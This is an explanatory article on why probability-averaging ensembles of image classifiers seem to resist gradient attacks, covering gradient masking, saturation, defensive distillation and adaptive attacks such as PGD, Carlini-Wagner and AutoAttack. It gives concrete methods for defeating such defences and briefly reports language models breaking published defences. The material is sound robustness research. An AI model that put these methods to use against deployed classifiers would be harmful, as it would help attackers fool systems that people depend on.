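# Why ensembles that average probabilities resist gradient attacks, and when the resistance is only apparent

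## Ensembles, probabilities and gradient attacks

An ensemble classifier combines the outputs of several classifiers, its members, into one prediction. People build ensembles mostly for accuracy, because neural networks trained from different random starting weights make partly different mistakes, and averaging cancels some of them. Researchers have also proposed ensembles as a defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier err. They hope that an alteration that fools one member will not fool the rest.

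Many of these ensembles turn each member's scores into probabilities and average them or count votes. Such ensembles have repeatedly survived attacks that follow the model's gradient, including the widely used attack of Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner. But most of those that researchers later tested with an attack designed for them failed. An ensemble may therefore survive a gradient attack because there are few adversarial examples near the test images, or because there are many that the attack didn't find.

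### Adversarial examples and attackers

An adversarial example for an input $x$ with correct class $y$ is a nearby input $x'$ that the classifier assigns to a class other than $y$. An attack is targeted if it must produce one particular wrong class, and untargeted if any wrong class counts as success.

The perturbation limit $\epsilon$ sets how far a "nearby" image may be from the original. The usual test case is CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with a limit of 8/255. Each colour value of each pixel runs from 0 to 255, and the attacker may change every one of them by at most 8, about 3% of the range. This is called an $\ell_\infty$ limit because it caps the largest single change, regardless of how many pixels change. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that such limits describe real attackers poorly, but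 defend their use, arguing that a model that fails under so narrow a limit will almost certainly fail under a more realistic one.

A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture, its weights and how the defence works. A black-box attacker doesn't know the weights, and may only be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. Black-box attacks often rely on transfer, the tendency of adversarial examples made for one model to fool another, even one with a different architecture.

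Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and perturbation limit. Clean accuracy is the same share with no attack. *Strength in Numbers* (Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues, 2018) reports that normally trained CIFAR-10 networks, including a two-member ensemble, had robust accuracy close to 0% at a limit of 8/255 once the attack ran long enough. The standard remedy is adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples that an attack generates against it during training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 98 robust models on the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10 at this limit, with an average clean accuracy of 87.49% and an average robust accuracy of 53.44%. The top entry had a robust accuracy of 73.71% in April 2026, so a new ensemble with a reported 80% or 90% would be well above the best listed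 result.

### From scores to probabilities

A classifier's last layer produces one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, $z_1, \dots, z_K$ for $K$ classes, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The probabilities are positive and add up to 1. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so they depend only on the differences between logits. With two classes, A and B, the only difference is the margin $d = z_A - z_B$, and the formula simplifies to $p_A = 1/(1+e^{-d})$. A margin of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a margin of 2 gives 0.88, and a margin of 10 gives 0.99995. Beyond that, increasing the margin barely changes the probability, and the probability's gradient is close to zero, a condition called saturation.

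Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model gives the correct class. The loss is near zero when $p_y$ is near 1 and large when $p_y$ is small. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, while an attacker adjusts the image to raise it, with the weights fixed.

For an ensemble of $M$ members, let member $m$ have logits $z^m$ and probabilities $p^m$. The mean-probability ensemble outputs

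$$\bar p = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p^m$$

and predicts the class with the largest entry. Its cross-entropy loss is $-\log \bar p_y$. Grefenstette and colleagues define their ensembles this way.

### Three ways to combine the members

Averaging probabilities is one of three common rules for combining members' outputs. A mean-logit ensemble averages the logits $z^m$, then applies softmax once or not at all. A majority vote counts how many members predict each class. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) gives the defender a choice between voting and probability averaging, while *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models* (2020) describes summing logits as the method used in most earlier work.

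The rules can give different predictions for the same image. Suppose an ensemble of three members classifies images as A or B, and one member scores A higher by a margin of 10 while the other two score B slightly higher.

| Margins for A | Mean logit margin | Mean probability of A | Votes for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, −2, −2 | 2.0: picks A | 0.41: picks B | 1 of 3: picks B |
| 10, −1, −1 | 2.7: picks A | 0.51: picks A | 1 of 3: picks B |

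If the first member's margin stays at 10 and the other two margins move together towards B, voting switches to B as soon as those two pass 0. Probability averaging switches at about −1.1, where each of the two members gives A a probability of 0.25. Logit averaging switches only at −5.

The reason is that a probability cannot exceed 1, so no member can contribute more than $1/M$ to $\bar p$, however extreme its logits. Raising the first margin from 10 to 100 barely changes the averaged probability but increases the averaged logit by 30. If two of three members each give the correct class a probability above 0.75, an attacker cannot change a two-class prediction by altering only the third member. When logits are averaged, one sufficiently extreme member can always overturn the prediction. However, real perturbations may not be able to move one member that far while leaving the others in place.

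The choice of combining rule also affects ordinary accuracy. *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026) compared the rules on CREMA-D, a collection of emotional speech clips, using members that each took one type of input, such as sound or video. Averaging logits gave the best accuracy at every ensemble size from two to eight, and averaging raw probabilities gave the worst. Averaging probabilities after rescaling the logits on validation data fell in between. *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models* reports that voting is more robust than summing logits. That result is harder to interpret because a vote count has no usable derivative, which is why gradient methods cannot train a voting ensemble end to end, as *To Ensemble or Not Ensemble* (2019) explains. A gradient attack must replace the count with some smooth quantity, and part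 of any advantage for voting may come from a poor choice of replacement.

### How gradient attacks work

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made projected gradient descent (PGD) the standard tool for both attack and adversarial training. Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit, PGD runs as follows.

1. Pick a random starting point within $\epsilon$ of the original image.
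2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value, which shows whether raising that value would raise or lower the loss.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry, and move every pixel value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project: pull any value that has strayed more than $\epsilon$ from the original back to the limit, and keep all values within the legal range for an image.
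5. Repeat for a set number of steps, and perhaps start again from another random point.

In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the projection and $L$ for the loss,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\, \nabla_x L(x^t, y)\right)$$

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used steps of size 2 on the 0–255 scale, taking seven steps during training and 20 in their hardest test. Because step 3 discards the gradient's size, a tiny gradient produces the same move as a large one, unless the computer has rounded it to exactly zero. Against an ensemble, the natural choice of $L$ is the loss of the combined output. Grefenstette and colleagues attack the whole ensemble this way, differentiating through the average into every member.

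The attack in Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, differs in two respects. It looks for the smallest perturbation that works, where PGD looks for the highest loss within a fixed limit. To do so it minimises the size of the perturbation plus $c$ times an objective $f$, and searches for the constant $c$ that gives the closest adversarial example. It also works on logits. For a target class $t$,

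$$f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\ -\kappa\right)$$

The inner part is the lead of the strongest rival over the target class; once it drops to zero or below, the attack has succeeded. The constant $\kappa$ sets how far past that point the attack should push. In its untargeted form, which evaluators often hand to PGD, this becomes the margin loss:

$$L(x', y) = \max_{i \neq y} z_i(x') - z_y(x')$$

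It is negative while the correct class leads and positive once another class has overtaken it, so its sign matches the classifier's decision.

Carlini and Wagner chose logits by experiment. They tried seven objectives on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and two of them differ only in whether they measure the gap between logits or between softmax probabilities. With randomly chosen targets, the logit version found an adversarial example every time, while the probability version succeeded in 44% to 74% of cases, depending on how the attack kept pixel values within the legal range. These tests used single networks. A mean-probability ensemble outputs $\bar p$ and no logits of its own, so an attacker must first decide what to put into the formula.

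*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks. The first two use a PGD variant that sets its own step size, one with cross-entropy and the other with a targeted margin loss that divides out the scale of the logits. The third, FAB, uses gradients to search for the smallest successful perturbation. The fourth, Square Attack, is a random search that uses no gradients. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it.

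### Why a failed attack proves so little

A successful attack produces an image within the limit that the model gets wrong, which anyone can check. If the attack fails, such an image may still exist, because the attack tests only a few dozen or a few thousand points out of an astronomically large number. True robust accuracy is the share of test images with no adversarial example anywhere within the limit. An attack can only remove images from that count, so the resulting figure is an upper bound. A lower bound requires a proof, and Carlini and Wagner note that proofs are much harder to obtain.

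Stronger attacks lowered the upper bound on the robust accuracy of the Mądry group's CIFAR-10 model. Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% against a single full-size gradient step (the fast gradient sign method), 50.0% against seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% against 20 steps. AutoAttack later reduced it to 44.04%. The drops shrink as the attacks get stronger, which is some reason to think that the true robust accuracy is close to this last figure.

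In Croce and Hein's tests, another model, a classifier by Pang and colleagues, correctly classified 89.48% of CIFAR-10 images when self-tuning PGD maximized cross-entropy, but 0.00% when the same method maximized the targeted, rescaled margin loss under the same perturbation limit. AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for 48 of 49 deterministic models, and the difference was more than ten percentage points for 13 of them.

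The problem in such cases is usually called gradient masking, which means that the model's gradients fail to lead an attack to adversarial examples that exist nearby. The term comes from *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), which gives the nearest-neighbour classifier as an example because its output does not vary smoothly with the input. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference and traced the apparent strength of seven to masking caused by the defences' own design. They broke six of the seven completely and the other in part.

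Masked gradients need not be small. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) studied an image classifier trained on single-step adversarial examples. Its average gradient was larger than an ordinary network's (0.17 against 0.10), but the loss curved so sharply around each image that the gradient's direction was useless to an attacker. A white-box single-step attack caused errors on 26.6% of test images, while the same attack computed on an unrelated network and then transferred caused errors on 36.3%. An attacker who knows the weights should do at least as well as one who doesn't, so this result is a strong sign of masking.

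The remedy is an adaptive attack, designed with full knowledge of the particular defence. It might use a different loss, a smooth substitute for a step that has no derivative, or, for a randomised model, gradients averaged over many random draws (expectation over transformation, or EOT). A defence may still survive an adaptive attack only because the attack is weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen published defences and reduced the robust accuracy of every one, although nearly all had come with adaptive evaluations by their own inventors. They found no single strategy that worked on all thirteen, and concluded that designing adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

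Croce and Hein offer AutoAttack as a minimum test. MeanSparse, a model near the top of RobustBench, scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would rank it first. An attack that replaces the component MeanSparse adds with a smooth approximation lowered the score to 73.10%, which puts the model second.

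## Three explanations of an ensemble that survives an attack

Researchers give three explanations for why ensembles survive attacks. Some hold that the protection is real, because few small perturbations fool enough members at once or because averaging removes what a gradient attack needs. Others hold that adversarial examples still exist but the attack failed to find them. A third group argues that combining models helps only when something else supplies the robustness, such as adversarial training or a mathematical proof.

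### The protection is real

A single perturbation usually has to fool several members of an ensemble to change the ensemble's prediction. For this reason, Strauss, Hanselmann and colleagues (2018) proposed ensembles as a complete defence in *Ensemble Methods as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks*. They averaged the probabilities of ten networks that differed in their starting weights, architecture or training data. When perturbations were kept small, no attack they tried reduced most members' accuracy to chance. They also pointed out that an ensemble improves accuracy on unaltered images, whereas most defences reduce it.

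*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (2019) argues that each member has its own region of perturbations that fool it, and that a perturbation must lie where several of these regions overlap to fool the ensemble. The defender should therefore train the members to shrink this overlap.

All members of an ensemble should rank the correct class first, so *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (Pang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) trains them to differ in how they spread the remaining probability over the wrong classes. Each member's wrong-class probabilities form a vector, which is scaled to length 1. For two members with vectors $u$ and $v$, the paper's measure of diversity is $1-(u\cdot v)^2$. This is 0 if both members give all their remaining probability to "dog", and 1 if one gives it all to "dog" and the other to "frog".

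An ensemble could be harder to attack if its members favor different wrong classes. Suppose the image is a cat and both members give "cat" the same probability. If both give all the remaining probability to "dog", the ensemble switches to "dog" once the probability of "cat" falls below a half. If one gives it to "dog" and the other to "frog", each alternative averages only half of the remaining probability, so the ensemble predicts "cat" until the probability of "cat" falls below a third. The attacker has to lower that probability further, but an attack that lowers it far enough in both members still succeeds.

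In *Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness*, Verma and Swami (2019) give the members different tasks. Each class has a codeword, a string of +1s and −1s, and each member learns to output a few of its digits. The ensemble picks the class whose codeword correlates best with the combined output. In one version, four members produce four digits each, and any two of the 16-digit codewords differ in eight places. Suppose every digit is right and an attacker then reverses all four digits of one member. The correlation with the correct codeword drops from 16 to 8, while the correlation with any other codeword can rise from 0 to at most 8, so an attacker with complete control of one member can at best force a tie.

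A separate explanation is that the members' gradients cancel when averaged. Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, studied Bayesian neural networks, which are ensembles whose members come from a probability distribution over weights that fit the training data. They assume that natural images fill only a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel values. With unlimited data and very large networks, every member fits the data on that surface perfectly, so a member's loss can rise only in directions that leave the surface. For each member whose loss rises in one such direction, an equally probable member has a loss that rises in the opposite direction. The two gradients cancel, so the average gives an attack no direction to follow, even if the attack could fool each member separately. Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues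 (2022), in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, later proved that the gradients cancel in infinitely wide networks, assuming the surface is flat.

The last explanation is that the Carlini-Wagner attack needs logits, which a mean-probability ensemble doesn't output. Liang and Samavi (2021), in *Towards Robust Deep Learning With Ensemble Networks and Noisy Layers*, try to hide the members' logits as well. They add random noise to the image each time someone submits it, so every layer of every member gives a noisy output. They avoid adding noise directly to the logits because an attacker could average it away by submitting the same image many times. A vote among 50 members recovers some of the accuracy lost to the noise.

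These arguments support two different claims. If diversity works as its proponents say, few adversarial examples exist within the perturbation limit. Cancelled gradients and noisy logits make adversarial examples harder to find, but could leave just as many of them. The arguments also conflict in places. Strauss and colleagues found that training each member on a different random sample of the data protected the ensemble better than using different starting weights. Carbone and colleagues expect such resampling to be ineffective, because it makes the members differ along the surface of natural images, while gradients cancel only if the members differ in directions that point away from that surface.

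### The attack failed

Gradient masking is one reason an attack can fail while adversarial examples remain. Athalye and colleagues list three ways in which a defence can spoil the gradient:

- It can shatter the gradient, making it missing or wrong, through a step with no derivative, such as a majority vote, or through rounding errors.
- It can make the gradient random, so that the gradient from a single draw is a poor guide to the model's average behaviour.
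- It can make the gradient vanish or explode, usually through a very long chain of computations.

Rounding alone can make a gradient attack fail. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports trained networks that gave one of two classes a probability of exactly 1, which left an attacker with gradients of exactly zero. It traces the problem to the limited precision of computer arithmetic, and a modified loss overcame it.

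Tramèr and colleagues chose three ensemble defences that they considered the strongest of their kind, including one by Pang and colleagues and one by Verma and Swami, and defeated all three. The defences had survived earlier attacks for different reasons. Verma and Swami's code passed the members' outputs through a sigmoid (an S-shaped squashing function), a logarithm, a softmax and another logarithm, which made the gradient numerically unstable. Removing the sigmoid and the first logarithm gave the attack a usable gradient. Tramèr and colleagues saw nothing in the training of Pang and colleagues' ensemble that should mask gradients. The original attacks on it had stopped too early, several of them after ten steps.

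The same reasoning casts doubt on one result from Strauss and colleagues. Their iterative attack was less successful when it averaged the gradients of all ten members than when it used only one member's gradient. They suggested that the members' gradients point towards different maxima and interfere with one another. But an attacker who knows all ten members can attack only one, so the result suggests that averaging the gradients was a poor way to attack. Strauss and colleagues acknowledged having tested only simple attacks.

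These critics want defenders to prove that diversity helps, but they don't claim that it is worthless. Tramèr and colleagues accept that some versions of the techniques they defeated may improve robustness, but ask for a strong adaptive evaluation before anyone makes that claim.

### Something else supplies the robustness

Grefenstette and colleagues agree that ordinary ensembles fail against strong attacks, but found that ensembles can be useful within adversarial training. They generate each adversarial example $\tilde x$ against the averaged output of the whole ensemble, and then update all the members together to reduce

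$$-\log \bar p_y(x) - \rho \log \bar p_y(\tilde x)$$

where $\rho$ sets the weight of the adversarial example. For comparison, they adversarially trained two networks separately and combined them afterwards. That ensemble had the same structure and the same number of weights, yet its robustness was closer to that of a single adversarially trained network than to that of the jointly trained pair. They concluded that the benefit comes from training the ensemble as one model.

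Combining the networks did help, because the jointly trained pair was also more robust than a single adversarially trained network of about the same total size. Grefenstette and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that this may be because each member is more confident on the images where it is robust, and so has more influence on the average there.

A certificate is a stronger source of robustness, because it proves that no perturbation within a certain distance, the certified radius, can change the prediction. Randomised smoothing is one way to get such a proof. It classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. Suppose the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, and a single noisy copy gets the winning class with probability at least $p_A$, where $p_A$ is more than a half. The certified radius is then at least

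$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative probability. With $\sigma = 0.5$, a $p_A$ of 0.9 gives a radius of 0.64, and a $p_A$ of 0.99 gives 1.16. These are straight-line distances in pixel space, with each colour value scaled to run from 0 to 1.

Liang and Samavi apply this result to their voting ensemble. Their proof is almost identical to the one for a single network and still relies on the noise. The ensemble affects the certified radius only through $p_A$, so it can enlarge the radius by making the answers on noisy copies more consistent.

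Verma and Swami object that certificates cover only very small perturbations. They cite a method that certifies distances of up to 0.5, but turning one black pixel white moves an image farther than that. The usual CIFAR-10 test allows all 3,072 colour values to change by 8/255, which moves the image a distance of about 1.74, so a certificate of 0.5 covers only some of the allowed perturbations.

### Does raising the attacker's cost count as protection?

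A defender can argue that making adversarial examples harder to find is worthwhile even if they still exist. Part of Liang and Samavi's stated aim is to make an attack take more effort and perhaps need a perturbation large enough for people to notice. Requiring a larger perturbation is robustness in the ordinary sense, but whether requiring more effort also counts depends on the attacker.

Athalye and colleagues argue that one defence is no more robust than another just because an adversarial example takes ten seconds to make against it instead of one. They would also assume that the attacker knows at least the model's architecture and how it was trained, and can submit inputs. Tramèr and colleagues add that it is not hard to stop an attacker who is unaware of the defence.

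Slowing an attack down doesn't make a model more robust, because the number of adversarial examples within the limit doesn't depend on how long they take to find. It can still help in practice when the attacker has limited time or queries. At one second each, a machine can make 86,400 adversarial examples a day, and at ten seconds it can make 8,640. Someone who needs a single image will hardly notice the difference, but someone who needs a million might give up, as might someone whose access the system's owner cuts off after a few hundred queries. However, an ensemble is an inefficient way to create this obstacle, because ten members of equal size require about ten times as much computation for every prediction the defender makes, as well as for each of the attacker's gradient steps.

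The argument also holds while the attacker doesn't know how the defence works. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) claims robustness only against black-box transfer attacks. It leaves unsolved the case of an attacker who knows that the defence alters images at random and who uses EOT against it.

An attacker's ignorance is weak protection for a public defence, and expertise is becoming easier to obtain. In March 2025, *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could break published defences without human help. One model broke 21% of the defences as implemented in their original research code. Language models have since become much better at long programming tasks, so defenders shouldn't count on a shortage of skilled attackers.

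### Where the explanations disagree

The three explanations give different answers to four questions, which experiments or proofs can address separately.

- Do missing logits stop the attack? An attacker with the weights can still read each member's logits, so the dispute is over whether a loss built from them works against the average.
- Do the members share adversarial examples? The diversity argument requires that they share few. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) derives a test from this: if diversity training really reduces transfer, adversarial examples made on a substitute model should fail against the ensemble.
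- Does a zero average gradient imply safety? The gradient describes the loss only in the immediate neighbourhood of a point, while the attacker may move some distance away. Bortolussi and colleagues limit their guarantee to gradient-based attacks, and note that the gradients cancel only on average, while those of individual members still vary.
- Does randomness leave a lasting obstacle? Averaging over $k$ independent draws reduces the random error in a gradient by a factor of $\sqrt{k}$, so an attacker can remove most of it by paying for more draws. Averaging doesn't remove a distortion that is the same in every draw. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) uses such a fixed distortion against attackers who see only the model's output scores.

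## How averaging probabilities weakens the attacker's gradient

Saturated probabilities first became well known through defensive distillation, a defence for single networks that seemed to stop almost every attack of its time. It turned out to work by making the logits so large that the softmax saturated. In an ensemble that averages probabilities, each member has its own softmax and can saturate in the same way. The members usually saturate by different amounts, which adds a difficulty for the attacker that a single network doesn't.

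### Defensive distillation

A softmax can include a temperature $T$, which divides the logits before the exponential:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A high temperature makes the probabilities more even. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, trained one network at a high temperature and used its output probabilities to label the training images. They then trained a second network of the same design on those labels, at the same temperature, and set the temperature back to 1 for predictions. They tested it with a targeted attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount. At $T=100$ the attack's success rate was 0.45% on MNIST and 5.11% on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.89% and 87.89% without distillation. The defence reduced clean accuracy by less than 1.4 percentage points and shrank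 the gradients by a factor of up to $10^{30}$.

Papernot and colleagues took the small gradients as a sign that the network had become smoother. They showed that a higher temperature reduces the gradient of the probabilities if the logits stay the same, and expected the effect to remain in the weights after the temperature returned to 1.

But training at a high temperature also makes the logits larger. Carlini and Wagner (2016) pointed out in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* that training pushes the correct class's probability towards 1. If the softmax divides the logits by 100, the network has to make them about 100 times larger to reach the same probability. They found that the absolute values of the ten logits summed to an average of 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one. When the temperature is set back to 1, the logits are no longer scaled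 down, and the softmax saturates. In a two-class softmax, adding 69 to an already large margin shrinks the gradient by a factor of $10^{30}$, so the tiny gradients are not evidence of smoothness.

Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by $T$ again before taking the gradient. With this and a few smaller changes, the few-pixel attack reached its target on 96.4% of MNIST images and changed 36.4 pixels on average. The same attack succeeded on 86% of images against an ordinary network and needed 45 pixels.

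Carlini and Wagner later applied their logit-based attack to distilled networks. The attack reached the target class on every image, and on MNIST they found almost no correlation (−0.05) between the temperature and the size of the perturbation. Distillation made some difference on CIFAR-10, where the average perturbation for a random target had length 0.60, compared with 0.33 for the ordinary network.

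Attacks that use the logits can still fail. Carlini and Wagner found that a version of the few-pixel attack that used logits also failed on distilled networks, because it treated all changes in logits as equally important. Raising an unlikely class's logit from −100 to −90 has no visible effect on the probabilities, but the attack gave it as much weight as a change of 10 in the leading class's logit. Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, had reported that distillation also resists the fast gradient sign method. Carlini and Wagner found that distilled networks still resisted this method after they divided the logits by $T$, and could not explain why.

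### The gradient of an averaged probability

Suppose an attacker tries to raise the ensemble's loss, $L = -\log \bar p_y$. Within member $m$, the softmax gives

$$\frac{\partial p^m_y}{\partial z^m_j} = p^m_y\left(1[j=y] - p^m_j\right)$$

where $1[j=y]$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. Differentiating $-\log \bar p_y$ with respect to $p^m_y$ gives $-1/(M\bar p_y)$, which equals $-1/\sum_k p^k_y$. The product of the two is

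$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z^m_j} = w_m\left(p^m_j - 1[j=y]\right), \qquad w_m = \frac{p^m_y}{\sum_{k=1}^{M} p^k_y}$$

*Why M Heads are Better than One* (Lee, Purushwalkam et al., 2015) derives this formula to explain a problem in training ensembles. The part in parentheses is the usual cross-entropy gradient of a single network. In a single network, the softmax contributes a factor $p_y$, which cancels the factor $1/p_y$ from the logarithm. In an ensemble, the logarithm contributes $1/\sum_k p^k_y$, which is the same for every member, so each member's $p^m_y$ remains. The resulting weights $w_m$ add up to 1, and a member that gives the correct class little probability gets little weight.

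This is a drawback for training, because the members that perform worst on an example receive the smallest gradients from it. Lee and colleagues trained ensembles of four small networks on CIFAR-10. Training the members separately and averaging their outputs afterwards gave 80.72% accuracy. Training them together gave 79.32% when the loss used averaged logits and 77.10% when it used averaged probabilities, about the same as a single network (77.06%). Lee and colleagues attributed the lower accuracy with averaged probabilities to numerical instability.

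An attacker might welcome the weights, since they favour the members that are still right. The trouble lies in the other part of the formula. With two classes, let $d_m$ be member $m$'s margin for the correct class. Then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial d_m} = -\frac{p^m_y\,(1-p^m_y)}{\sum_k p^k_y}$$

The size of this derivative is the member's gradient factor. The gradient with respect to the pixels is the sum, over all members, of this factor times the direction that lowers the member's margin. The product $p(1-p)$ is largest when $p$ is a half and falls towards zero as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. The member closest to undecided therefore has the most influence on the attack, while members that are confidently right or confidently wrong have very little.

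### An attack on a member that is already fooled

Suppose an ensemble has two members, A and B, and averages their probabilities over two classes. A favors the correct class by a logit margin of 20, which is a probability of almost 1. The attack has already fooled B, which gives the correct class a probability of 0.01, a margin of −4.6. The mean probability of the correct class is 0.505, so the ensemble is still right.

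Member A has a weight of 0.99 and member B a weight of 0.0099, but $1-p^m_y$ is only $2.1\times10^{-9}$ for A, compared with 0.99 for B. The gradient factors are about $2.0\times10^{-9}$ for A and 0.0098 for B, so a change in B's margin affects the loss 4.8 million times as much as the same change in A's. Unless a pixel has millions of times more influence on A's margin than on B's, B alone determines which way PGD moves that pixel, even though the attack has already fooled B.

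With only two members and two classes, attacking B alone could eventually work. The average switches class when the two margins sum to less than zero, so the attacker can either lower A's margin from 20 to below 4.6 or lower B's from −4.6 to below −20. With a third member, C, as confident as A, attacking B alone can't work, because the mean probability starts at 0.67 and stays above 0.66 even if B's probability falls to zero. PGD still acts almost entirely on B, whose gradient factor is 0.0049, compared with about $10^{-9}$ for A and C.

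In *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019) made 1,000 adversarial examples for an ImageNet classifier, taking 100 steps for each. The wrong class's probability reached 1 after the first few steps, while its logit kept rising. The steps after that point only waste time when attacking a single network, because the attack has already succeeded, but in an ensemble they use up perturbation that the attacker needs for the other members.

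The choice of loss changes the imbalance a great deal. These are the gradient factors for A and B in the two-member example:

| Loss the attacker raises | Factor for A | Factor for B | B's factor relative to A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-\log$ of the averaged probability | $2.0\times10^{-9}$ | 0.0098 | 4.8 million |
| Sum of the members' separate cross-entropies | $2.1\times10^{-9}$ | 0.99 | 480 million |
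| Cross-entropy of the averaged logits | 0.00023 | 0.00023 | 1 |

Summing the members' separate cross-entropies makes the imbalance between their gradients a hundred times worse, because that loss lacks the weights $w_m$. The imbalance therefore comes from the softmax inside each member, and averaging the probabilities partly corrects it. Averaging logits avoids it completely, because the same factor then scales every member's gradient.

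The ensemble may still be vulnerable. A perturbation that lowers B's margin may lower A's too, if the members share weaknesses. A longer attack may also overcome the imbalance. This could be one reason why robust accuracy fell from 38% to 2% when Grefenstette and colleagues attacked a plain ensemble with more steps.

### When a small gradient matters

PGD uses only the signs of the gradient, so a small gradient is not in itself a problem for it, though it would greatly slow an attack that moves in proportion to the gradient. In a single two-class network, saturation multiplies the gradient of every pixel by the same positive factor, $1-p_y$, which leaves the signs unchanged. The signs also stay the same in an ensemble whose members all have equal margins, because the members share a common factor. If the margins differ, the members' gradients are scaled by different factors, which changes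 the direction of their sum. PGD takes the signs only after adding the gradients, so some of the signs can change.

A gradient of exactly zero, however, leaves the image where it is, because the sign of zero is zero, and the next step produces the same zero again. Computers usually store these values as 32-bit numbers, and the closest such number below 1 is about $6\times10^{-8}$ away, so $p_y$ rounds to exactly 1 at a margin of about 17. With 16-bit numbers this happens at a margin of about 8, and with 64-bit numbers at about 37.

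At first only the correct class's term, $p_y - 1$, becomes exactly zero, because a 32-bit number can still hold the rival class's tiny probability. The gradient then still pushes the rival's logit up but no longer pushes the correct one down. *Busting the Paper Ballot* explains that the smallest positive 32-bit number with full precision is about $1.2\times10^{-38}$, and the smallest of all is about $1.4\times10^{-45}$. In a two-class softmax, the rival's probability falls below these limits at margins of about 87 and 103, and beyond the second margin the whole gradient is zero.

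*Busting the Paper Ballot* found zero gradients in networks that nobody had designed as a defence. The networks classified scanned ballot marks, an easy task on which they were almost always right. The paper ran 20 steps of PGD on 500 filled and 500 empty marks, and the first gradient from one network, a ResNet-20, was exactly zero for all 1,000. A linear classifier never produced a zero gradient on these images.

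The standard remedy for rounding is to work with logarithms and use the log-sum-exp identity:

$$\log \sum_i e^{a_i} = a_{\max} + \log \sum_i e^{a_i - a_{\max}}$$

Subtracting the largest exponent first ensures the sum contains a 1, so it can't overflow or drop to zero. The attacker applies the identity inside each member to get $\log p^m_i$, then across members to get $\log \bar p_i$. A probability of $10^{-50}$ is too small for a 32-bit number, but its logarithm, −115, is easy to store.

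Computing the correct class's log-probability for a confident member still requires adding about $2\times10^{-9}$ to 1, and the computer rounds the result to 1. The attacker should instead sum the wrong classes' probabilities, using their logarithms, and increase $\log(1-\bar p_y)$ computed from that sum. Member A's wrong class has a log-probability of −20, which the computer can handle without this rounding problem.

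This gives the attacker an accurate gradient, but one that is still lopsided. With two classes, any smooth loss that rises as $\bar p_y$ falls has a gradient in the same direction, so rewriting the loss does not change the ratio of 4.8 million between B and A. Rounding can still erase A's contribution when the computer adds it to B's, even if it has computed both correctly. A 32-bit number holds about seven significant digits, so this happens if A's margin exceeds about 21.

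### Dividing the logits by a constant

Multiplying all of a network's logits by the same positive number doesn't change any prediction, but it can make cross-entropy useless to an attacker. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) notes that, for a correctly classified image, a large enough multiplier makes the computed gradient exactly zero, so PGD gets stuck. An attack that uses differences between logits involves no exponential, so it runs into numerical problems only at much larger multipliers.

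Croce and Hein reversed the process on a CIFAR-10 classifier by Atzmon and colleagues. PGD with cross-entropy left 78.94% robust accuracy, close to the clean accuracy of 81.30%. The figure was identical for three step sizes, with and without momentum, as expected if the gradients were zero and only the random starting points had any effect. Croce and Hein then divided the logits by 10, 100 and 1,000 before running PGD. Rescaling restored the gradient, which had been zero in almost every entry, and PGD gave a much lower and more realistic robust accuracy. Under the full AutoAttack suite, the model's robust accuracy was 40.22%.

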